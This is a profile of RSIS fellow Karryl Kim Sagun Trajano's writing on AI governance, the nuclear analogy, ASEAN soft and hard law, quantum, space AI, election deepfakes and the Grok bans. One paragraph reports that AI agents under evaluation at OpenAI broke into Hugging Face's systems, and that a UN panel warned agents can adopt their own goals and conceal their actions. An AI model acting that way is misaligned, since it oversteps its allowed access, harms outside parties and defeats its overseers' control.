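# Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano on AI, emerging technologies and security in Asia

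## Who Trajano is, and her comparison of AI with nuclear weapons

Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano is a Filipino research fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a think tank and graduate school at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. She writes on artificial intelligence, quantum technology, space and new forms of energy, and on what they mean for Southeast Asia's security. Julius Cesar Imperial Trajano, who writes on biosecurity at the same school, is a different person.

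She came to security studies from librarianship. RSIS lists a bachelor's degree in library and information science (2007) and a master's in technology management (2011), both from the University of the Philippines Diliman, and a doctorate from NTU's school of communication and information (2019). She also lectured there on information management and researched science, environmental and health communication. Her journal articles deal with polarisation on the Wikipedia biography of Ferdinand Marcos and the online harassment of women journalists in the Philippines. Her work on AI also looks at what people know and how others mislead them, and includes surveys of public opinion in Singapore.

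She works in Future Issues and Technology (FIT), an RSIS research cluster that looks for topics involving both science and national security, ideally before they reach the mainstream. RSIS's *Future Issues and Technology 2025* (2025) lists three team members: Benjamin Ang, a law graduate who heads the cluster; Trajano; and Ysa Marie Cayabyab, an associate research fellow.

Much of FIT's advice concerns the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the region's main intergovernmental organisation. Its members keep full sovereignty and, unlike the European Union, it has no parliament that can make binding law. So it works through soft law, meaning guidelines, frameworks and roadmaps that states or companies can ignore without punishment. One example is the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, released in February 2024. A decree that Thailand had under review in 2025 would instead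 be binding regulation, which a state can enforce with penalties, in this case against operators who fail to register high-risk AI systems.

FIT studies the future mostly by asking other people about it. Its bulletin, *Science, Technology and Security*, which Trajano co-edits in the school's Future Issues series, gathers short pieces by experts, most of them from outside FIT. Issues have covered AI (September 2023), space (January 2024), energy (June 2024) and quantum technology (April 2025). Trajano and Cayabyab (2025), in *Future Issues and Quantum*, explain that in the quantum issue a UN disarmament researcher wrote on supply chains, a lecturer in Malaysia on that country's experience, and a Singapore physicist on international cooperation. Ang and Trajano (2024), in *Emerging Technologies and National Security*, explain that Southeast Asia has a smaller pool of science and technology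 researchers than the West, and that many of them work in technical organisations that give little thought to security. FIT therefore relies on outside experts and tries to ask them the right questions.

Trajano's two commentaries on the nuclear comparison and her 2025 article on quantum technology contain no scenarios and no dated predictions of her own. In the quantum article, she asks "what if" the region falls behind, then cites an outside projection of the industry's size in 2035. RSIS's *Science, Technology and Security* (2024) includes a projection of a trillion-dollar space economy in 2040, but it comes from a contributor, the space executive Lynette Tan. Trajano's own claims are that a harm will follow unless governments act, so later events can test their direction but not their timing.

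### Lessons from the atomic agency

The nuclear comparison was already common when Trajano adopted it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. A month later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for overseeing AI, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres then backed a similar watchdog for AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* cites similar views from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and, in 2019, from Bill Gates.

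Trajano asked a more practical question in RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023): what could AI regulators copy? She wrote the commentary alone that September, a month after a first piece advising ASEAN on international AI rules.

She begins with how long it took to regulate nuclear technology. The physicist Alvin Weinberg called for regulation before a US Senate committee in December 1945, four months after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The United States kept the technology almost wholly military until the 1950s, when it saw that shutting out private firms would leave it behind. Eighty-one nations approved the IAEA's statute in October 1956, and the agency came into being in July 1957, more than eleven years after Weinberg spoke. Trajano attributes the late start to wartime secrecy. She argues that regulators could move faster on AI because it needs no such secrecy and people already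 discuss its dangers in public.

One lesson she draws is that a single body, ideally under the UN, could bring American, European, Chinese and ASEAN rules closer together. She calls it by its proposed name, the "International Artificial Intelligence Agency". Governments and companies could also share information, as the IAEA's members do about reactors and emergencies. She thinks this matters because industry has overtaken academia in producing AI systems. Advanced countries could also help others build skills, as the IAEA does for nuclear safety, through education and training, staff development, and knowledge management and networking.

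The agency she describes in her September piece coordinates, informs and trains. Her list leaves out inspection, which is what most people know the IAEA for. The omission makes the agency easier for states to accept, and it also means she never has to say what an AI inspector would examine.

Others had already attacked the whole comparison. In June, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that the parallel was distorting the conversation about regulation, and an article from a policy institute, CIRSD (2023), answered the critics the same summer. Trajano grants that the match is inexact, and most of the criticism doesn't undermine her modest list, since sharing information and training people are sensible for almost any risky technology. For the same reason, little in the list depends on anything specifically nuclear. A small literature on the comparison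 has since developed. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on the nuclear domain and sorted their concerns into four areas: the early governance of new technologies, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Trajano's September piece fits under international institutions. Her next piece turned to security and is much darker in tone.

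### Two races and three obstacles

*We Need to Prevent a Global AI Arms Race Now* (Trajano and Ang, 2023) was first published in The Straits Times on 8 December. Trajano and Ang observe that the nuclear race was military, whereas AI has two races. In one, major countries compete to build the most powerful AI-guided weapons. In the other, technology companies and powerful states compete for commercial dominance, and companies release tools without adequate safeguards because each wants to be first to market. As an example of the damage, they cite a man in China who lost 4.3 million yuan (more than S$800,000) when a deepfake face-swap led him to believe he was sending money to a friend.

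They worry that in the military race, AI systems on opposing sides could react to each other so quickly that a clash escalates beyond human control. They liken this to the "flash crashes" of financial markets, in which automated traders respond to one another's trades and prices collapse within minutes. The mechanism is plausible, though they infer it from markets and cite no military case. The comparison may even understate the danger. A stock exchange can suspend trading, but no one has authority over two hostile armed forces to order a halt, so any pause would have to be built into the systems or agreed on before fighting starts.

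The obvious remedy is an AI version of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, with a body like the IAEA to inspect for violations. Trajano and Ang do not idealise the nuclear treaty. It left five states with their weapons, a handful of others stayed outside it, and the world still holds more than 12,000 warheads. They suggest AI rules could do better if states agreed on them before the technology took off "in a big way".

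They see three obstacles:

- Private companies, more often than states, develop and distribute AI, so a treaty would have limited effect on them. Governments' struggles with social media companies are the precedent.
- Nuclear weapons need reactors and enrichment plants. AI, they write, needs only "an ordinary office space" and is hard to detect.
- A nuclear test is conspicuous. Someone could test AI discreetly, for instance by spreading hate speech and images anonymously around the world.

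They recommend that the major powers do joint research and agree on safety standards, and that militaries build safeguards and human control into their systems. They also want companies to test their tools against misuse and accident, and regulators to hold them responsible. Academics, journalists and civil society should keep the public and policymakers aware of the dangers, and the public should hold governments and companies to account.

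Apart from the line about regulators, these proposals are soft law or weaker, and the two authors partly acknowledge the difficulty. They call cooperation between Washington and Beijing improbable as long as each government frames the competition as an arms race. They also doubt that militaries will restrain themselves without outside pressure or the certainty of mutual destruction. They propose applying that pressure through diplomacy, trade and moral persuasion, and cite as a success the push for company executives to commit to net-zero emissions. This is the weakest step in the piece, because executives have to please customers and shareholders, while a defence ministry that believes its rival is pulling ahead has much less reason to give in to such pressure.

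### What an office can hide

Trajano's claim about the office changed between the two commentaries. In September she wrote that any ordinary-looking office could be a hub for the *criminal use* of AI. In December she wrote that people could *develop* AI in one. The first claim is right, and the face-swap fraud is a fair example. The second is true of building small models and of adapting open models that others have trained and published, since anyone can copy such a model and run it out of sight. It is not true of training the most advanced systems from scratch, which takes large data centres and many specialised chips.

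Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China. These controls would make little sense if a company could train a leading model on ordinary office computers.

Trajano's own essay and AI bulletin contained material for this objection. In January 2024, a month after the arms-race piece, she and Ang warned that export restrictions could limit access to AI models and the chips they run on, and noted that Washington was trying to block Chinese access even through third countries. Jayakumar (2023), in *Ethics and Philosophy and Technology Are Colliding Right Now*, an essay in her bulletin, went further. Shashi Jayakumar, a former coordinator of FIT, mentioned proposals to track chip sales and monitor all data centres. He also cited a report that Chinese entrepreneurs had discussed sending models to countries like Singapore for training on better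 hardware, and thought that American pressure on Singapore could follow.

None of this makes the inspectorate feasible. One government wrote the chip controls to hold back a rival, whereas an inspectorate would need states to agree to open their data centres to each other. Jayakumar thought mutual verification would take decades, if it came at all. There is also a technical problem. Nuclear inspectors work with fixed "significant quantities" of material (8 kg of plutonium or uranium-233, or 25 kg of uranium-235). A brief from a Prague research centre, PRCP (2024), argues that any such threshold for computing power will keep moving, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. An inspector could therefore find a data centre and still not know how much computing power there should cause alarm, which is a stronger version of Trajano and Ang's second obstacle than the one they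 gave.

Trajano and Ang's other two obstacles to a treaty are not equally convincing. Private ownership does not by itself prevent one, since states can bind their own companies, and commercial firms also run nuclear plants. A treaty depends on whether the home government wants to bind them. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), President Donald Trump gathered leading executives in September 2026 to sign an agreement that focused mainly on self-regulation, roughly the outcome Trajano and Ang feared.

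In discussing hidden tests, Trajano and Ang had pictured a malicious group quietly testing a weapon. They had not imagined a case like the one in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the breach in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) and warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. The evaluation was run by a well-known company, and outsiders had reason to look into it only because the agents got out.

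### What the UN built instead

The agency that Trajano hoped for does not exist. In December 2023 she and Ang placed their hopes in a new UN advisory body, which they described as having 38 experts; the UN's *Governing AI for Humanity* puts the number at 39, from 33 countries. The body's final report, in 2024, made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a network for building capacity, a global fund, a data framework and an AI office in the UN secretariat. The report later raises the question "An international AI agency?" in its reflections on institutional models, but does not recommend creating one.

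The UN's plans include two of Trajano's three lessons, shared information and capacity building, but not the third, her commentary's headline idea. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* gives a reason to expect this. In the nuclear case too, states adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

Governments have since built the lighter parts. The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, and its 40 members first met on 3 March 2026. They released a preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, warning that AI capabilities were outpacing "governments' ability to adapt". The panel assesses evidence and does not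 carry out inspections, although its September brief on the OpenAI breach suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

Guterres had asked for a new international body in 2023. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that at a summit in Barbados in November 2026, he urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Participants also proposed regional pools of chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, whereas the capacity building Trajano had in mind was training. According to an AFP report in Folha de S.Paulo, *Chefe da ONU pede acordo global para conter riscos da IA* (2026), the obstacle was the contest between the United States and China for leadership in AI. Trajano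 and Ang had said the same three years before, and this judgement has held up better than their others.

Guterres is stepping down after a decade in office (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026), so his one-year deadline will fall to a successor. The nuclear comparison may remain in use after he leaves. In September, one of the candidates for his job was again calling for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

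## Her advice to ASEAN on AI rules, quantum technology and space

Trajano first advised ASEAN on AI in August 2023, two months after it announced that it would write a guide on AI governance and ethics. She asked for much less then than she would two years later. In *How ASEAN can Contribute to International AI Governance Frameworks*, a commentary for RSIS, she looked at what the region could learn from the European Union, the United States and China.

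She called the European approach risk-based, the American one rights-based and the Chinese one content-based. The EU's AI Act, then still a draft, would ban some uses of AI, put guardrails on high-risk ones and treat the rest leniently. She faulted it for letting companies assess their own risks and for giving people no way to complain. The White House's October 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights offered non-binding principles on civil rights. China's draft rules of April 2023 barred material that might subvert state power and made providers answer for the legality and truthfulness of their systems' output and training data. She noted that China, unlike the EU and the United States, already had departments that could penalise a company for breaking the rules.

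She advised ASEAN to join whatever UN body came to oversee AI, share more information among its governments, and study expert and public opinion in each country. It should also manage risk, recognise rights and oversee the trustworthiness of content without stifling innovation. Her advice combines one element from each of the three powers' approaches but leaves out the penalties. She did not ask any ASEAN state to pass a law. Singapore wanted to understand AI better before legislating and had built AI Verify, a toolkit for testing AI models, and she presented this approach as prudent.

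### Singapore first

By September 2025 she was less patient with soft law. In *Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance* (2025), a brief for the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American research institute, she argues that states should move from soft law to binding regulation once they have the technical and administrative capacity. RSIS reissued the text at the end of the year with Benjamin Ang as co-author. The two had taken a similar position in August 2025 in *Soft but Ethical*, a paper for the Safer Internet Lab that also covers data protection. They write that voluntary rules are flexible and help national systems work together, but they also point to fragmented laws, a lack of enforceable safeguards and growing misuse of AI.

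The brief covers the ten countries that then belonged to ASEAN, which differ widely. Singapore has the most elaborate soft law. In 2019 it published a national AI strategy and a Model AI Governance Framework for private companies. It released AI Verify in 2022, a second strategy in 2023 and a framework for generative AI in 2024. Its financial regulator has issued guidance for the financial sector.

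Thailand has struggled to finish an AI law. Its draft decree on high-risk systems borrows the EU's risk-based approach. The government had already published a draft when Trajano wrote in August 2023, and two years later she described the decree as still under review. Meanwhile, Thai officials were drafting a separate act to lower regulatory barriers for AI companies.

The Philippines has no general AI law, but several of its binding laws apply to AI. The Data Privacy Act of 2012 requires anyone who uses automated processing on personal information to get people's consent and register the processing with the National Privacy Commission. The cybercrime law covers offences involving deepfakes, and a separate resolution requires openness about AI in election campaigns. This complicates Trajano's contrast between soft law and binding regulation, since a state can punish many misuses of AI under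 laws written for other purposes.

Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos had neither a national AI strategy nor an AI agency when Trajano wrote. Cambodia had opened a public consultation on a draft strategy in June 2025, and one of its secretaries of state promised to "regulate, not strangulate" AI. Censorship and weak infrastructure held Myanmar back. Trajano fears that if these three countries fall further behind, they could delay binding rules for the whole region.

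She therefore wants Singapore to adopt binding AI rules first. Its Cybersecurity Act shows that it can enforce technology law, and she thinks holding back could set a bad example. She believes binding rules would close gaps that bad actors exploit, help courts settle disputes over AI, and attract investors by marking the region as trustworthy.

The point about investors needs more support than she gives it. She also says Singapore's light rules keep it competitive and let it cooperate on AI with countries like Australia under few restrictions. Both effects may be real, but they work against each other, and she offers no investment figures to show which is stronger. Her 2023 commentary suggests why Singapore might decline the role. In explaining why universal rules would take time, she wrote that countries ahead in technology might prefer not to be constrained by new rules.

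### The case for waiting

Much of the region is short of people who could enforce an AI law. Tech for Good Institute's *The Balancing Act* counts six ASEAN members with national AI strategies. Cambodia and Laos are drafting theirs, while Brunei, Myanmar and Timor-Leste, which joined ASEAN in 2025, have none. Because ASEAN has no legislature, a binding regional agreement would need the consent of governments at all these stages. They would probably have to write it loosely enough for the least prepared member to follow, or some members would fail to apply it.

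Soft law has also been quicker to produce. ASEAN followed its 2024 guide with a supplement on generative AI in January 2025 and a Responsible AI Roadmap that March, according to Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026). Thailand's decree was under review throughout that period. Because AI changes so fast, being able to revise a text within a year is useful, even if nobody can punish a company for ignoring it. Countries with few AI companies also have reason to fear that a strict law copied from Europe would keep new ones from starting.

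An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes voluntary rules as a possible stopgap while governments build capacity. It also warns that members may diverge in the meantime, each following the EU, the United States or China. Modern Diplomacy treats members' uneven capacity as a reason for a binding agreement now. That seems to get the order wrong, because a treaty can oblige Laos to supervise AI systems without providing the staff to do it.

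Trajano's conclusion is more cautious than the rest of her brief. She writes that the region's experience shows that responsible AI does "not always require sweeping laws at the onset". This is consistent with her call for binding regulation if she means that trust and skills should come first and law later. She names Singapore as ready and the three least prepared states as not ready, but she doesn't say how governments in between would know when they are ready, so one that would rather wait could quote her in support.

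### Vietnam goes first

Trajano wrote in her 2025 brief that no ASEAN member state had enacted a dedicated, binding AI law. Vietnam adopted its first AI law, Law 134/2025, later that year, and RSIS kept her sentence unchanged in the year-end reissue. The law took effect in March 2026, making Vietnam the first country in Southeast Asia with a comprehensive AI law in force, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026).

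Vietnam's AI law regulates systems by risk level and requires transparency and human supervision (Viet Nam News, *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 3)*, 2026). By July the government had named 46 high-risk systems that would face closer oversight (Vietnam Briefing, *Vietnam Identifies 46 High-Risk AI Systems Under New AI Law*, 2026).

Events have therefore moved in the direction Trajano wanted, but not in the order she proposed. Vietnam was not her candidate. She had compared its approach to Brunei's, while noting that it already had binding rules for particular sectors, and had listed ethical concerns, infrastructure gaps and fragmented governance among its problems. She wanted states to build capacity before legislating. Vietnam legislated while she still listed those problems, which suggests that political will can matter as much as readiness.

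Vietnam's example also weakens the argument that binding law must hinder innovation. The same statute provides for AI infrastructure, training and support for businesses, according to Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 2)* (2026). Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026) reports that Vietnamese generative AI systems that meet the conditions can also be tested in a "sandbox" that gives their developers legal protection during the trials. The law is still new, so it is unclear whether this combination will work, and companies will judge it by how officials apply it.

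ASEAN as a body has stayed with soft law. In the *Bangkok Digital Declaration* (2025), ministers widened their AI working group's remit to include laws and regulations, though the group cannot make any. Twentytwo13's *Asean Digital Ministers' Meeting welcomes adoption of Asean Digital Masterplan 2030* reports that the ministers have since adopted a declaration setting up an ASEAN AI Safety Network, which the region's leaders had approved in 2025.

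### What the Masterplan says about AI

To support her argument, Trajano wrongly claims that the ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2025, the region's main digital plan, does not mention AI in its 140 pages. She infers that its drafters may not have foreseen AI's potential, and that ASEAN issued its 2024 guide "to catch up".

The plan does mention AI several times. ASEAN (2021) listed AI among the technology trends of the next ten years and predicted that it would be "very powerful in specific problem areas". The plan's action 2.7 was to adopt a regional policy for guidance on AI governance and ethics, and the accompanying text suggested a regional guide to promote understanding and trust. The guide of February 2024 therefore looks more like a planned step that ASEAN carried out on time than an attempt to catch up. *Soft but Ethical*, which appeared two weeks before the brief, fits this better because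 in it Trajano and Ang call ASEAN's approach to data protection and AI governance "anchored" by the same Masterplan.

The correction doesn't undermine her main argument and may even strengthen it. ASEAN anticipated AI in 2021, but gave the action medium priority and planned only voluntary guidance. She could have criticised that choice instead of an oversight that did not happen.

She later made the same complaint about quantum technology. This complaint was better founded, because quantum appears in neither the plan's table of technology trends nor its summary list of actions.

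### Depending on other people's quantum computers

A quantum computer uses the behaviour of matter at very small scales to do certain calculations that are beyond ordinary computers. In *Can ASEAN secure a quantum future* (Lowy Institute, November 2025), Trajano expects such machines to help with simulation, optimisation and secure communication, and to complement AI. She worries that most ASEAN states lack the experts, laboratories and equipment to build their own.

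Her example is Malaysia, which gets access to quantum computers mainly through partnerships with suppliers. Such partnerships let a country take part early, but can leave it dependent on the vendor, with few people who understand the machines. The danger grows when governments restrict the trade, and Trajano points out that the United States and others already control exports of even low-performance quantum devices. She says rivals in space eventually shared projects, but she sees quantum research moving towards secrecy and national standards.

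She is more positive about Singapore. She opens with the arrival of Quantinuum, which she calls the world's largest quantum company, and takes it as a sign of Singapore's growing importance. Quantinuum is also a foreign vendor, but by her reasoning the two cases differ in how much each country builds alongside what it buys. Singapore has a national strategy and, by her account, the region's first quantum-safe network. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Quantum Technology Emerges as Growing Topic of Interest* (2025) puts the strategy's research funding at S$300 million over five years.

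Encryption is the more urgent part of her argument. Much of the encryption that protects banking relies on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that a powerful enough quantum computer could solve. Trajano wants the region to adopt two defences. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers and replaces the vulnerable mathematics with problems believed to be hard even for quantum computers. Quantum key distribution sends encryption keys as quantum signals, usually particles of light, which an eavesdropper would detectably disturb. She presents the two together, but her worry about vendors applies more to key distribution, because it needs special equipment that most of the region would have to import, while a bank can install new cryptography largely as a software update.

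She ends with three priorities:

- **Coordination.** ASEAN should replace its ad hoc working groups with a permanent mechanism for common standards, definitions and security protocols.
- **Skills.** Governments should pay for education, local talent and partnerships that give people practice in building things as well as buying them.
- **Planning.** The next Digital Masterplan should cover quantum technology, with early uses such as disaster warning.

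The planning item is the only one for which she gives a concrete use, and she oversells it. She says that quantum machine learning for disaster warning could bring "immediate benefits", but a few lines later she says that quantum "will not transform Southeast Asia overnight". Her article also came out when there was little time left to change the next Masterplan, for 2026 to 2030. ASEAN's digital ministers welcomed its adoption two months later, in January 2026.

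The region has made a little progress on coordination. The first ASEAN Quantum Summit took place in Malaysia three weeks after she wrote, and six of the 11 members had announced national quantum initiatives by March 2026, according to RSIS's *Southeast Asia's Rising Quantum Ecosystem* (2026). A summit falls far short of the permanent mechanism she wants. She has since looked outside the region for partners. *Australia-ASEAN Cooperation on Emerging Technologies* (Hastings and Trajano, 2026) uses quantum research and governance as its case study.

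On quantum technology, as on AI, Trajano sees uneven capacity among ASEAN countries as the problem, with Singapore ahead. But for quantum technology she asks only for common standards and better preparation, not binding regulation.

### AI in orbit

For *AI in Space Technologies* (2024), Trajano, Tsyrulneva and Chua interviewed five space experts from Singapore's government, companies and universities in May 2024. The experts saw an opening for Singapore in data about the equator, where a shortage of observations makes climate models less accurate. The report attributes the shortage to satellites whose orbits "typically leave out the equatorial region". That is too strong, since a satellite circling over the poles crosses the equator twice on every orbit, though it passes over any one place there less often than places near the poles. The remedy is an orbit close to the equator, like that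 of the Indonesian satellite LAPAN-A2, which was launched into one in 2015 and so passes over Indonesia more often.

AI can make better use of existing observations, but it cannot supply the missing ones, as two of the interviewees pointed out. A satellite that analyses its own images can send down the result instead of terabytes of raw data, which saves scarce radio capacity. AI also helps researchers map damage after disasters. The Earth Observatory of Singapore, where Iuna Tsyrulneva works, produced flood and damage maps within a week of Super Typhoon Rai, which struck the Philippines in 2021.

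The three authors recommend a National Space Strategy, more data sharing and more training. Their evidence of a talent shortage is loose because they compare 2,800 technology graduates a year with a 2020 forecast of 60,000 job openings across the whole technology sector. Five interviews can show what people in the field think it needs, but those people are likely to favour more public support for it. The most useful finding may be that some companies do not want to share their satellite data, which is awkward for the recommendation on data sharing.

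In *SpaceAI for Sustainability*, Trajano and Tsyrulneva (2025) extend the argument from Singapore to the region. National space programmes there rarely share data or standards, even though haze, storms and illegal fishing cross borders. They propose federated learning, in which each country trains a common AI model on its own data and shares only what the model has learned. They also suggest that partners upload approved models to one another's satellites, for instance to spot ships or fires. Federated learning is a sensible answer to worries about sovereignty because each country keeps its raw images. Governments would still have to agree on what to look for and who may see the results.

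In February 2026, Trajano and Tsyrulneva (2026) wrote sceptically in *Southeast Asia's AI Data Centre Advantage* about data centres in orbit, which American and Chinese companies were planning as a way to escape limits on power and water. Space is cold, but it has no air to carry heat away, so a data centre there needs large external radiators that add weight and cost. Radiation damages electronics, and tropical cloud and rain disrupt laser and high-frequency radio links to the ground.

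They also cite communication delays of more than 100 milliseconds as a reason to process data in orbit. A tenth of a second hardly matters for a picture of a forest. The volume of data, which the 2024 report stressed, is the better reason. They conclude that early orbital centres will mostly process data from other satellites and will not replace data centres on Earth.

Trajano and Tsyrulneva expect Southeast Asia's data centre market to reach US$30.47 billion by 2030, but they found no publicly announced orbital computing project led from the region. They don't advise the region to build one yet, and suggest that Singapore instead work with its neighbours on a network of ground stations. When monsoon clouds block the signal over Singapore, a station under clear sky could receive the data and send it back by undersea cable. ASEAN could also extend its model contracts for cross-border data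 to cover data in orbit. These are the most practical proposals in Trajano's space writing, because they use cables and contract templates that the region already has. Singapore has announced a National Space Agency, but Trajano and Tsyrulneva are still asking for the national strategy that Trajano and her co-authors recommended in 2024.

Although Trajano works at a school of security studies, she says surprisingly little about conflict in this article. She mentions cybersecurity and data sovereignty but does not consider an attack on an orbital data centre. Nimra Javed, a researcher at the Center for International Strategic Studies AJK, objects in another Lowy Institute article that moving data centres off the Earth would put AI infrastructure "in a domain already shaped by military competition". Ground stations spread across several ASEAN countries would help with cloud cover but would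 not protect the satellite from attack.

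## AI fakes in elections, a disaster and the Grok bans

A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. Trajano has written about deepfakes in an election, deepfakes after an earthquake, and Grok, a chatbot that altered photographs to make people appear undressed. Over two years, she went from calling for better-informed voters to praising governments that blocked Grok.

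### Indonesia's 2024 election

Two days after Indonesia voted on 14 February 2024, Trajano and Nuurrianti Jalli, a communications scholar at Oklahoma State University, drew lessons for the rest of the region in RSIS's *AI and Elections* (2024). It was too early to say much about the vote, so they relied partly on an example from the United States, where an AI robocall in President Joe Biden's voice had just told people in New Hampshire to skip the primary and save their votes for November. They also cited an Indonesian deepfake of the late president Suharto urging people to vote for the Golkar party. They were surprised that the General Elections Commission took a hands-off approach to AI in campaigning and left voters to sort real from fake.

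Trajano and Jalli recommend detection software that draws on local information, public education about AI, attention to the tactics of earlier campaigns, and policies that academics, companies, the media and the public help to write. They don't ask for a law against deepfakes. Under the education proposal, which reflects Trajano's training as a librarian, information professionals would teach people in places like public libraries, and those people would teach others. Trajano and Jalli also reject the idea that only poorly educated voters fall for fakes, since cloned voices have fooled chief executives.

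Education works best if people believe fakes because they cannot recognise them, but partisans may believe a fake because they want it to be true. Muhtadi and Wihardja (2024), in *Deepfakes and Selective Belief*, studied how party loyalty affects which Indonesians see deepfakes and which believe them. Trajano and Jalli mention falsehoods that confirm people's biases, but they think that teaching people how knowledge is produced can reduce the problem, which seems optimistic for partisan voters.

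A year later Trajano had changed her mind about the main danger. In *Southeast Asia Faces AI Influence on Elections* (The Strategist, 2025), she and her RSIS colleague Adhi Priamarizki argue that worry about deepfakes has distracted people from microtargeting, in which campaigns use AI to send tailored messages to narrow groups. The messages arrive through private channels or as "dark posts", advertisements that do not appear on the advertiser's page, which makes them hard for outsiders to check. In Indonesia, they write, campaigns targeted young voters, who made up about 60 per cent of the electorate.

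Trajano and Priamarizki found that Indonesian campaigns used AI more often to polish a candidate's image than to attack an opponent. Prabowo Subianto's campaign presented the former general, who won the presidency, as a cuddly grandfather known for his cheerful dances, and the researchers say this drew attention away from corruption and the economy. There were attacks too, such as a fake audio clip of a party leader scolding Anies Baswedan, one of Prabowo's rivals.

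An article in Time called AI's effect on the 2024 elections underwhelming, partly because the viral deepfakes were so poor. Trajano and Priamarizki reply that an AI image can work because people like it, even if it convinces nobody. This is a good answer, but it does not support their warning about microtargeting. The cuddly image of Prabowo was public, and they give no example of a covert message, though such messages are by nature hard to find. Fulcrum's *Election integrity in the age of artificial intelligence* also lists targeted advertising and personalised messages among the ways AI entered campaigning, so the concern is common, but the article does not show how widespread microtargeting is in Indonesia.

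By now Trajano wanted rules "more binding than a guide or roadmap". She and Priamarizki favour openness over prohibition, calling blanket bans "an easy cop-out" that may push AI use out of sight. When OpenAI barred political campaigns from using its tools, Prabowo's team turned to Midjourney, a rival image generator. Trajano and Priamarizki point to the Philippines, where the election commission made candidates register their digital campaign platforms and allowed AI if they disclosed it, but banned deepfakes. They find gaps in Singapore's election rules, which apply only during the official campaign period, protect only candidates, and exclude private conversations.

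### The Myanmar earthquake

A 7.7-magnitude earthquake struck Myanmar on 28 March 2025, and people felt it in Bangkok, about 1,000 km away. Five weeks later, Trajano and Keith Paolo Landicho, who works on disaster relief at RSIS, examined the false content that followed the earthquake (*Disasters and Disinformation*, Landicho and Trajano, 2025). The military had shut down telecommunications, which left people desperate for news, and profiteers exploited this with clickbait that earned advertising money. One viral video showed invented destruction in Mandalay, with temples in the wrong places.

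Atkinson (2025), in *AI-generated videos go viral after deadly Myanmar earthquake*, found that AI fakes about the earthquake had gained millions of views within days. But much of the false material was made without AI. Radio Free Asia's *Does a video show aftermath of Myanmar earthquake in March?* (2025) traced a widely shared photo of a broken road to New Zealand in 2011, and a picture of a dog supposedly helping rescuers to a Czech photographer's stock images. A detector that looks only for signs of AI would not flag either image.

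Landicho and Trajano say that false information can delay rescues, make people less likely to follow safety instructions and disrupt coordination between relief groups. These risks are plausible in the first hours after an earthquake, when search teams have little time, but Landicho and Trajano do not document a rescue that went wrong because of a fake. The CDAC Network's *Snapshot* (2025) gives a broader picture from that August, when many communities could not get the trusted information they needed to reach aid, while rumours and hate speech spread fear and violence. Armed conflict and digital repression had already damaged the flow of information before the earthquake, so it is hard to say how much of the harm came from AI.

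They want ASEAN's disaster agencies to add measures against disinformation to their procedures, which currently have none, and to share information in real time. Their model is Ukraine, which uses AI tools to spot coordinated propaganda, has set up government centres to respond to it, and gets help from European partners. They admit that a war in Eastern Europe differs from a disaster in Southeast Asia.

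The Ukrainian model has two further problems. The first is that Ukraine faces an organised enemy, while many of the Myanmar fakes came from people chasing advertising revenue. Context, a news site that Landicho and Trajano cite, describes both creators and platforms earning money from viral posts. Stopping those payments during a disaster might do more than detecting propaganda, and it would also cover the recycled photos. The second problem is that a national centre in Myanmar would have answered to the same military that cut off communications and, as Landicho and Trajano note, kept up airstrikes in the earthquake zone. Their regional proposal is much better for that reason.

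In December, Erokhin and Landicho (2025) wrote in *The New Disaster Frontier* that ASEAN's focus on using AI to predict disasters was not enough. ASEAN has not yet widened that focus in the way Landicho and Trajano wanted. In the chair's statement of its May summit in Cebu, ASEAN (2026) backed a new framework for disaster response with better digital coordination and information sharing, but the statement's paragraphs on disasters do not mention false information.

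### Three countries block Grok

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into X, his social network. By early January 2026, users were asking it to alter photographs of real women to show them in revealing clothes. Some of the pictures were of children. On 9 January X limited image generation to paying users.

Indonesia blocked Grok the next day. The communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a violation of human rights and dignity, and her ministry summoned X to explain itself. According to Antara (2026), Indonesia's state news agency, the ministry relied on a 2020 regulation that gives it broad power to restrict platforms that fail to moderate prohibited content.

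Malaysia followed on 11 January, blocking Grok but not the rest of X. Its communications regulator had sent the companies notices on 3 and 8 January demanding technical safeguards. Bernama, the Malaysian state news agency, reported that X's replies dealt mainly with how users could report bad images, and that the regulator wanted the company to address risks in "the design and operation" of the tool. So Malaysia wanted xAI to prevent such images, not just respond to complaints about them.

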